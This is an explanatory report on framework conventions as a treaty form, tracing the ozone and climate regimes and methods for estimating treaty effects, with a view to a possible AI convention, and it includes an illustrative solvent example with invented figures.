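# Framework Conventions and Fast-Moving Technologies: What Tobacco, Climate, Cybercrime and Other Treaties Show for AI

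## Framework conventions and how their effects are measured

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general aims, broad duties and standing institutions, and leaves detailed rules for later. Governments have used the form mostly for environmental problems, as in the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the 1992 United Nations conventions on climate change and biological diversity. The World Health Organization used it for tobacco in 2003. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on artificial intelligence for signature.

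Governments tend to use framework conventions when a problem worries many of them but few can yet agree on what to do about it. Such a treaty is relatively easy to sign, but its effect is much harder to establish, because a state that joins may already have planned to do what the treaty requires, and the problem may shrink or grow for unrelated reasons.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making treaties. It covers written agreements between states under international law, whatever their title. The terms "convention", "agreement" and "protocol" therefore have no fixed legal weight, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. But states often choose the word "declaration" because they do not want to be bound.

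Negotiators begin by adopting a text. The default rule at a diplomatic conference is a two-thirds vote, but *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) describes how environmental negotiators in practice work by consensus, accepting a passage once no state objects to it. They put disputed wording in brackets and resolve the objections one at a time. Any determined state can hold up a sentence, which is probably one reason so much treaty language is vague.

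States then sign the treaty, which usually does not bind them to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* says that when a treaty is subject to ratification, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process. The signatory must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state binds itself by ratifying the treaty, normally after its parliament has approved the text. A state that did not sign can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

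Even a state that has ratified a treaty need not carry out its provisions until the treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, typically after a fixed number of states have ratified. Until then it has the same duty as a signatory, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The wait can be long. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, and many treaties let a state enter reservations, which exclude or modify particular provisions for that state alone. Changing the text requires the consent of every party unless the treaty sets an easier procedure.

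### The two-step model

Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, pointed out that framework conventions have no legal definition or fixed model. She found that they commonly state the objectives of the whole regime, set broad commitments for the parties, and create a general system of governance. Agreements made alongside the convention or after it supply the detailed rules and specific targets.

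The broad commitments are vague, but they bind states from the day the convention enters into force. Villalobos and Maas observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty designs for AI, that such commitments typically oblige states to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies and strategies. A state can hardly breach such a clause except by doing nothing. Duties to do research, exchange information and report are the usual exception to this vagueness, and some conventions spell them out in detail from the start.

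The convention creates a conference of the parties (COP), a regular meeting of its member states that reviews the treaty and takes further decisions. A secretariat handles administration between meetings. Gehring traces these bodies to bad experience with "sleeping treaties", such as a 1940 convention on nature protection in the Americas, which had no institutions of their own and could not easily be adjusted. He calls the newer design an "incomplete contract", a term from economics. The parties knowingly leave some matters undecided and agree on who will decide them later.

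Most specific duties are set out in a protocol, a later treaty attached to the convention, which states must ratify separately. Usually only parties to the convention may join its protocols, and no party has to. A convention that nearly every state has joined can therefore have a protocol that binds only a few dozen of them, so a convention's membership figures are a poor guide to which states have specific duties.

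Parties can also add detail without a protocol. Some treaties keep their technical rules in an annex that the parties can change without a full amendment. An early example is the 1946 whaling convention, whose detailed regulations are in a schedule that members can amend by a qualified majority. COPs also adopt guidelines and decisions, many of which are not binding. These routes matter a good deal for technology because a change to an annex, unlike a new protocol, often doesn't need a new round of ratifications.

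### Where the model came from

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution shows why states settled on this design. In the 1960s, the Nordic countries were in a dispute with the United Kingdom over pollution drifting across the North Sea. According to Gehring, they took the issue first to the Council of Europe, then to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and finally to the pan-European talks between East and West. Only the East-West talks, which included the United States and Canada and had détente at stake, produced a treaty.

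The parties still disagreed about cutting emissions of the main pollutants, so the 1979 convention required no cuts. It set up a structure for further negotiation and required parties to cooperate, report and provide information. The Barcelona Convention on pollution in the Mediterranean, adopted three years earlier, also used protocols, but a state could ratify it only by accepting substantive protocols at the same time. The 1979 convention had no such condition, so states could join while promising very little.

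The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution entered into force in 1983. By 2007 eight protocols were in force, extending it from sulphur dioxide alone to virtually every important air pollutant. This is good evidence that the convention led to new obligations, but weaker evidence that those obligations reduced pollution, since European power stations were also moving from coal to gas for reasons that had little to do with the treaty.

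### Piecemeal treaties, hybrids and the argument over the model

Matz-Lück contrasts the framework convention with the piecemeal treaty, a self-contained treaty on one narrow issue, with detailed duties from the start and no planned protocols. States have favoured piecemeal treaties for arms control. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, itself contains the duty to accept nuclear safeguards. A hybrid convention falls between the two, with specific duties where states already agree and broad duties elsewhere. Her example, which Villalobos and Maas also use, is the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste. It regulated the movement of waste across borders in detail but left the contested issue of liability for a later protocol.

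The argument for the framework model starts with the fact that it lets states postpone contentious subjects. Phelan and Pillai (2021), in *International Health Law in Perspective*, a background paper for the panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, note that negotiators can move such a subject into a protocol so that it does not block everything else. States that dislike the protocol can still join the convention, so its breadth, meaning the number of states it includes, grows early.

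Postponement also leaves time to learn. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester made this case in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2008), for a technology whose risks nobody could yet measure. Governments may not know how severe such a risk is, or even whether it exists, and they will refuse concrete commitments until they do. A convention lets them organise research and reporting in the meantime and use the results to work out where their interests lie. A detailed treaty might fix an early guess for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

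Gehring adds a political mechanism. Once a convention exists, its meetings and scientific reviews put repeated pressure on reluctant governments to reconsider. Domestic campaigners can use the same occasions. The strength of this pressure has to be tested empirically, and regimes' records differ widely.

However, broad duties do not oblige anyone to do much. Abbott and his co-authors concede that a framework convention by itself can have little effect on behaviour in the short term. Villalobos and Maas also worry that, while a minimum duty leaves ambitious governments free to go further, less ambitious ones may treat it as all that anyone expects of them.

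Protocols may also be slow, and Matz-Lück's explanation for this is the strongest objection to the model. She argues that states choose a framework because they are already in a political stalemate, and that the convention does not remove it, so the negotiators of the first protocol face the same stalemate. The ordinary law of treaties applies to conventions and protocols alike, and she concludes that they are not in themselves easier to negotiate, or more flexible, than other agreements. Gehring cites Lawrence Susskind's *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994), which called the approach "fundamentally flawed", though he thinks Susskind blames it for problems that affect treaty systems in general. When the nanotechnology proposal appeared, the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder replied that the risks left no time to negotiate a convention, and that a moratorium should come before any other regulation.

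Much of this dispute depends on what each side assumes would happen without the framework. If the alternative is no treaty at all, a vague convention with reporting duties has little downside and may lead to a stronger agreement. If a smaller group of states would otherwise have signed something detailed, the convention may have used up the available political will on generalities, a risk that Phelan and Pillai acknowledge. The detailed treaty would have had more depth, meaning its members would have departed further from what they would have done anyway.

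### What counts as an effect

Measuring depth requires distinguishing between legal change, behavioural change and impact. Suppose a country joins a treaty on an industrial solvent that leaks into drinking water, and its parliament caps solvent use. The cap is a legal change, meaning a new national law. If factories then buy less solvent, the treaty has been followed by behavioural change, a difference in what firms, people and officials do. Impact is the resulting change in the problem itself, here cleaner wells and fewer sick people.

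Any step in this chain can fail. Inspectors may never enforce the cap, or factories may comply by switching to an equally toxic chemical. Legal change is the easiest step to count, because governments report their new laws to the secretariat, but it is the weakest evidence that a treaty works. Compliance is also poor evidence, because a state whose factories never used the solvent complies from the first day without changing anything.

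A treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, and comparing members with the countries that stayed out is often misleading, because governments join most readily when joining is easy, for instance because their industry has already found a substitute. Suppose solvent use falls by 20 per cent among members and by 5 per cent among non-members. If the members would have cut their use by 17 per cent anyway, the treaty accounts for only 3 points of the 15-point gap. The other 12 are a selection effect, the bias that arises because states join treaties they already intended to comply with. Selection can occasionally run the other way. If the countries that join are those with the fastest-growing problem, a simple comparison understates the treaty's effect.

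### Two ways to estimate the counterfactual

Interrupted time series tests whether a trend changed level or slope when a treaty began. Synthetic control compares a treaty member with a weighted average of similar non-members. The invented figures below, in thousands of tonnes of solvent used per year, show how each method works. Country A joins the solvent treaty, which binds it from the start of 2006. Countries B and C never join.

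| Year | Country A | A's old trend, extended | Country B | Country C | Half B, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| 2002 | 98 | 98 | 116 | 80 | 98 |
| 2003 | 96 | 96 | 112 | 80 | 96 |
| 2004 | 94 | 94 | 108 | 80 | 94 |
| 2005 | 92 | 92 | 104 | 80 | 92 |
| 2006 | 87 | 90 | 98 | 78 | 88 |
| 2007 | 83 | 88 | 92 | 76 | 84 |
| 2008 | 79 | 86 | 86 | 74 | 80 |
| 2009 | 75 | 84 | 82 | 72 | 77 |
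| 2010 | 71 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 74 |

A government keen to praise the treaty would point out that A's use fell from 92 to 71 after it joined, a drop of 21. An interrupted time series corrects for the decline that was already under way. Before the treaty A's use was falling by 2 a year, and if that had continued it would have reached 82 in 2010. With t as the number of years since 2001, and D equal to 0 before the treaty and 1 from 2006 on, the analyst fits this line:

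use = 100 − 2t − 3D − 2D(t − 5)

The term −3D is the change in level, meaning that use in 2006 was 3 lower than the old trend implied. The last term is the change in slope, meaning that use fell by an extra 2 a year after that. By 2010 the two add up to 3 + (2 × 4) = 11, so the estimated effect of the treaty is 11 of the 21. Real data are noisy, so the analyst would also have to check whether breaks of this size could arise by chance.

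The method's weakness is that it assumes nothing else affected use in 2006. Use also began to fall that year in B and C, although neither had joined, which suggests that something else did. Perhaps a cheaper substitute came on the market.

Synthetic control uses this information to find weights on the non-members that reproduce A's history before the treaty. Here half of B plus half of C matches A exactly from 2001 to 2005. In real studies a computer picks the weights from a larger pool of countries, and the match is only approximate. The same blend after 2006 is the counterfactual. It reaches 74 in 2010, against A's 71, so the estimated effect is 3. To check the result, the analyst can repeat the procedure on each non-member as if it had joined. If the non-members also show gaps of 3, the result for A is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect.

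An estimate of 3 may also be wrong. If the treaty led solvent makers to reformulate their products worldwide, it also reduced use in B and C, and comparing A with the blend understates the effect. Selection bias can also remain, because matching on past use does not account for a minister in A who had decided in 2005 to ban the solvent regardless of the treaty. The method also needs non-members, and some conventions have almost none. The climate convention, for example, had 197 parties by Phelan and Pillai's count. In such cases researchers have to rely on trends, or on protocols that some states joined and others did not.

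Effects can also begin before a convention formally enters into force. Gehring observes that states often start negotiating the next round of rules before then, and firms may change their plans as soon as the text is public. An analyst who looks for a break in the data only at entry into force can miss these earlier effects.

### Comparing regimes when technology moves

The tobacco, climate and biodiversity conventions are informative for AI where technology changed after they were adopted, as when e-cigarettes spread after the tobacco convention, solar power became cheap under the climate convention, and gene editing arrived under the biodiversity convention. Their subjects are not themselves fast-moving technologies, so the tobacco convention should not be treated as a test of how to regulate software. Computer crime and autonomous weapons are closer to AI because the technology is the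 subject of the rules.

Change of this kind is difficult for any treaty. Binder's *Change and the Law of Treaties* describes an inherent tendency of treaties to "freeze" the law when they are adopted. The framework model is partly an attempt to avoid this, and four questions help to judge how well it has done so in a given regime.

The useful measure of how quickly a framework convention leads to specific duties is the time from its adoption to the day such a duty binds the states that matter most for the problem. That day can come years after states adopt a protocol.

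Treaties differ in how much national discretion they leave, meaning each state's freedom to choose its own measures, targets, exemptions or reservations. Even a precise duty can leave the hard choice to each government, for example when every state sets its own target.

What changed against the counterfactual? The answer should keep laws, behaviour and impact apart, and a before-and-after figure with no comparison deserves little weight.

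A treaty's original wording is sometimes general enough to cover a product that did not exist when states signed. In other cases, the COP can extend the rules through an annex or a decision. Otherwise, the parties need an amendment or a new protocol, and must wait for ratifications again.

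## Ozone: the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, would drift up there intact and break apart in ultraviolet light. The chlorine they released would then destroy ozone in a cycle:

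Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The two most common CFCs last about 50 and 100 years in the air, so ozone recovers only decades after emissions stop.

### A convention with no cuts in it

By the early 1980s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned CFCs in most aerosols. The European Community had cut its aerosol use by 30 per cent and capped its production capacity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) how each camp then proposed its existing policy as the rule for everyone. An aerosol ban would have required nothing more of the American-led group, and a cap suited the Community because its plants were running well below capacity. Neither side gave way, so the delegates who met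 in Vienna in March 1985 adopted a convention without a protocol.

The 1985 *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges its parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities that harm or are likely to harm the ozone layer. They must also cooperate on research, observation and information exchange, but only within their means and capabilities. The convention lists CFCs in an annex on research topics but does not require parties to reduce them.

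The conference's resolutions, recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985), dealt with interim funding and administration and asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to keep working on a CFC protocol, for adoption in 1987 if possible. The convention entered into force only in September 1988, a year after states had adopted that protocol, so its legal duties cannot explain the protocol. If the framework stage helped, it did so through its timetable and scientific workshops.

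### From Vienna to Montreal

Two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Scientists still disputed its cause when states adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and the aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out two weeks later. Governments had agreed to halve CFC use based on a theory, rising emissions and an alarming, unexpected drop in Antarctic ozone.

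Agreement was easier because a small number of chemical companies in a few rich countries made nearly all CFCs. The American firm DuPont alone produced about a quarter. A government could regulate a few dozen factories instead of millions of refrigerator owners, and could measure what those factories shipped.

Firms developed substitutes partly because they expected regulation. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the late 1970s but shelved most of the work around 1980, when the threat of new American rules receded. In 1986 the company said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. American producers came out in favour of international limits the same year because they feared domestic rules that would not apply to their European rivals. In 1987 the substitutes were plausible but mostly not on sale. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found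 ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Cuts by date, and how the parties tighten them

The protocol limits production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and multiplies each tonne by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 set at 1. CFC-113 has a value of 0.8, so a country that gives up 8 tonnes of CFC-11 can keep 10 tonnes of CFC-113. Governments can choose which chemicals and uses to cut first, and whether to use bans, taxes or quotas, but the protocol fixes the total and the date.

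The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and the first limit applied from that July. The main producers thus had a specific duty a little over four years after the convention was adopted. The original cuts were too small to stop chlorine from accumulating, so the parties tightened them twice in five years.

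| Version | Limit on the main CFCs, relative to 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989; 20% cut from July 1993; 50% cut from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995; 85% from 1997; full phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994; full phase-out from 1996, with small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers |

They could move this quickly because of the adjustment procedure in Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years. Based on their reviews, a meeting of the parties can change the schedule for any chemical that the protocol already controls. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The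 change binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the United Nations notifies them, and no parliament has to ratify it. The United Nations notice *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995) shows the usual pace. The parties agreed on 7 December 1995, and the new limits took effect on 5 August 1996.

Adding a chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In September 1997 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997), the adjustments entered into force in June 1998. The amendment did not enter into force until November 1999, and it then bound only a minority of parties.

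### Trade limits, a grace period and a fund

Article 4 required each party to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and exports to them from 1993. From 1992 most parties also had to refuse goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-parties. Negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but the parties later dropped the idea as unworkable. A non-party that could show it was meeting the limits anyway was exempt from the bans. Later amendments extended the bans to other chemicals. For example, the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) bans imports of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from non-parties.

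Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. India and China still stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. In London in 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as re-equipping a refrigerator factory for a new coolant. Donors pledged $160 million for the first three years and a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries then accepted their own phase-out of the main CFCs, with a freeze in 1999, a 50 per cent cut in 2005 and an end to use in 2010.

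Rich and poor countries have equal weight on the fund's executive committee, and the fund's size is still the hardest issue to negotiate in the regime. For 2027 to 2029, the parties' technical panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the November talks in Kigali. The parties settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office. The leftover money suggests that some countries lack workable projects as well as cash, but the total is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

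### Kigali: regulating the substitutes

Industry replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but are strong greenhouse gases. By the 2010s HFC use was growing fast, mostly in air conditioning, so the protocol's success in protecting the ozone layer was adding to global warming. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol's scheduled cuts, funding and, from 2033, trade bans to HFCs. Most rich countries must cut HFC use by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze theirs in 2024 and must cut by 80 per cent by 2045. India, Pakistan and some hot, oil-producing states have until 2047.

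Because this was an amendment, each state had to ratify it. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had done so, according to allAfrica. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that nearly all parties met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. This is encouraging but weak evidence of the amendment's impact. Most developing countries' limits depend on their average use in 2020 to 2022, so firms had a reason to buy heavily in those years, and some of the fall may be the end of stockpiling.

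The 2022 ozone assessment by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, a figure that the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) repeats. The Ozone Secretariat gives a figure of up to 1°C, but that includes the effect of more efficient cooling equipment as well as the change of gas.

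### Production, chlorine and the world avoided

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Few other treaties have seen behaviour change on this scale, though governments report the data themselves. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

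Ozone itself is a noisier measure. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps the cold air in which ozone breaks down. It added that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. Wildfire smoke, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle also affect the hole (*Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes*, 2023), so neither year is much evidence about the protocol. The full 2026 edition of the WMO and UNEP assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic,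 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

To estimate what the controls prevented, scientists use atmospheric models to simulate a "world avoided", in which CFC use keeps growing. In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues assumed growth of 3 per cent a year, which would make production ten times as large by 2065 if compounded from 1987. Their simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubled in the northern summer at middle latitudes. *Quantifying the Ozone and Ultraviolet Benefits Already Achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), by Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, covered a shorter period and so needed less extrapolation. It found that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger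 by 2013 without the controls.

These studies show what unchecked CFCs would have done, and the chemistry behind them is solid. They give an upper bound on the treaty's effect, because they assume that without a treaty no government would have restricted CFCs for 80 years, even as a hole opened over the Arctic.

### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler made the sceptical case in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). In their model, each country weighs only its own costs and benefits. It cuts CFCs until the benefit to itself of one more tonne, MBᵢ, equals the cost of cutting that tonne, MCᵢ. Full cooperation would go further, because each country would also count what its cut is worth to everyone else:

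voluntary cuts: MBᵢ = MCᵢ

full cooperation: MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MCᵢ

Murdoch and Sandler tested the voluntary model on the emissions of 61 countries between 1986 and 1989, before the protocol required any reduction. Emissions had already fallen substantially, and richer and politically freer countries had cut more, as one would expect if governments were acting to protect their own citizens. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the protocol might be largely symbolic, recording cuts that its members were willing to make anyway.

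American cost estimates fit this reading. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites US Environmental Protection Agency figures from the late 1980s that put the cost of the protocol to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit at $3,575 billion, chiefly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The benefit would still have been $1,363 billion if the United States had made the cuts alone, so by these estimates it had good reason to make them even without a treaty.

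In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett showed that a treaty with many members can usually hold together only if it achieves little beyond what they would do separately. His *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) argues that Montreal avoided this problem because its trade measures changed the incentives. Suppose that joining costs a government 5 and that its own cuts are worth 2 to it. Without trade measures, it saves 3 by staying out. Now suppose that exclusion from trade with members would cost it 6 if every other country had joined, and proportionally less if members made up a smaller share of the market. Once members make up more than half of the market, exclusion costs more than 3 and the government does better to join. Each new member then raises the cost of staying out for the rest. The two-thirds threshold for entry into force meant that members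 would already make up most of the market when the protocol took effect.

If Barrett is right, the trade threat works without anyone carrying it out, which makes its effect hard to see in data. The best evidence is which countries joined and when. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and had been expanding its CFC production, joined in February 1992, three months before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect. But the Multilateral Fund was starting up at the same time, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the trade threat from that of the money. Every country is now a party, so there are no non-members left to compare.

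The two arguments mostly concern different countries and years. Murdoch and Sandler's data end before the first trade ban began in 1990, so they cannot show whether such bans worked. The data do make it likely that rich countries would have cut deeply without a treaty, though some of the early cuts could have come from firms preparing for a text they had seen by 1987. It is harder to believe that China, India and South Korea would have voluntarily given up a cheap chemical by 2010. The protocol probably had its largest effect in those countries, and in preventing production from moving to countries without controls.

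### CFC-11: the emissions nobody reported

CFC-11, once the standard gas for blowing insulating foam, tested whether the parties could detect cheating. By 2010 reported production was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had nonetheless risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012.

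They inferred emissions by comparing how much CFC-11 was destroyed each year with how much the total in the air fell. The air held about 5.4 million tonnes, and sunlight destroys about one part in 52 each year, or 104,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 54,000 tonnes. After 2012 the yearly fall shrank to about 37,000 tonnes, which implies emissions of 67,000 tonnes. Some CFC-11 leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but those leaks should have been shrinking. Montzka's team also found that changes in the winds could explain only part of the slower decline.

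Global averages cannot locate a source, so for *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used readings from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there jump when the wind arrives from a polluting region. The team ran weather models backwards to find where each polluted air mass had been, then calculated the emissions that best matched the readings. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The extra emissions came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also found 18 Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

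The Chinese government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal plants. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008 to 2012 level. A companion paper led by Park found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. The parties imposed no penalty, and exposing the illegal production was apparently enough because the government was able and willing to act.

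The damage was small because the episode was short. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2019) modelled a case in which foam makers had produced about six times as much CFC-11 as had yet escaped and then wound production down over ten years. In that case, the ozone hole recovered about two years later than it would have without the emissions. But detection took some five years and depended on research stations that happened to be downwind and that the protocol does not require. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties again discussed new stations for poorly covered regions and again failed to agree. They also asked for more study of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, because the air contains more of it than countries' reports account for.

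Other emissions are legal. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent leaks and that this use would shrink. Production for feedstock has grown instead, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6 per cent. If that continues, they estimate, ozone recovery at middle latitudes will come about seven years late, a longer delay than the one modelled for the illegal CFC-11. The parties failed to agree on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The protocol does not cover dichloromethane, a solvent. Chinese emissions of it rose so fast in the 2010s that Antarctic recovery could be delayed by about five years even if world emissions stay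 at their 2019 level, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. Controlling dichloromethane would take another amendment and another round of ratifications, because an adjustment cannot add a new chemical.

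## Climate: the UN framework convention, Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators copied the ozone regime's sequence of a convention followed by a protocol, but their problem was much harder. They had to deal with power stations, vehicles, furnaces and cleared land in every country, where the ozone regime had dealt with a few dozen factories. In 1990 most of these sources of emissions had no affordable substitute. The 1992 convention put general duties on all member countries, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol put binding caps on rich countries' emissions, and the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each government write its own target.

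### The 1992 convention

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit a month later. Its aim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, is to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system. The convention does not specify how much warming is dangerous.

Every party to the convention must compile an inventory of its emissions, adopt a national programme of measures against climate change, and report on both. Rich countries, listed by name in an annex, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, and the richest of them must pay poor countries' reporting costs. The United States refused a binding target, so the convention includes a return to 1990 emissions only as an aim, and a government that adopted policies but missed the aim was not in breach.

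The convention entered into force in March 1994. A year later, at the first COP, in Berlin, the parties agreed that the rich countries' duties were inadequate and began negotiating a protocol. They also agreed that the protocol would contain no new commitments for developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that bound rich countries to cuts without also committing developing ones.

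### Kyoto's caps

States adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December anyway. As Almer and Winkler (2015) set out in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, 37 industrialised countries and the European Union committed to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels. Each cap covered the five years from 2008 to 2012 together. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted an 8 per cent cut therefore had this allowance:

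100 × 0.92 × 5 = 460 million tonnes

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country could emit more than its cap if it bought allowances from other capped countries or earned credits under the Clean Development Mechanism by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

Kyoto's caps were binding, but governments had negotiated them one by one. Japan and Canada each promised a 6 per cent cut, while Iceland could emit 10 per cent more than in 1990. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and their economies had shrunk so much that they could expect to have spare allowances to sell. Australia won a rule that raised its 1990 baseline by nearly 20 per cent by including emissions from land clearing, according to the conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*.

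A country that exceeded its emissions cap had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. This penalty worked only if the country stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and accepted another cap. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused caps for the second period, 2013 to 2020. That period required an amendment, which did not have enough ratifications to take effect until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

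Specific duties took far longer to arrive than in the ozone regime. Kyoto entered into force in February 2005, nearly 13 years after the climate convention was adopted, and its caps applied from 2008. The United States, which emitted 17 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, signed the protocol but never ratified it. China, the largest emitter today, was classed as a developing country under the convention and so had no cap.

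### Estimating what the caps changed

Most countries with emissions caps under Kyoto met their targets. Many observers credit the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The collapse of Soviet-era industry had also left Russia and its neighbours well below their caps before the caps were negotiated. Economists have therefore tried to estimate what capped countries would have emitted without Kyoto.

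*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compares 40 countries' average carbon dioxide emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007, before and after the years when most parliaments ratified the protocol. Emissions per head grew by 4 per cent in countries with caps and by 20 per cent in the rest. Subtracting one change from the other (a difference-in-differences estimate) gives a gap of 16 percentage points. Much of this gap came from faster economic and population growth in the uncapped countries. After allowing for both, the gap was about 8 per cent.

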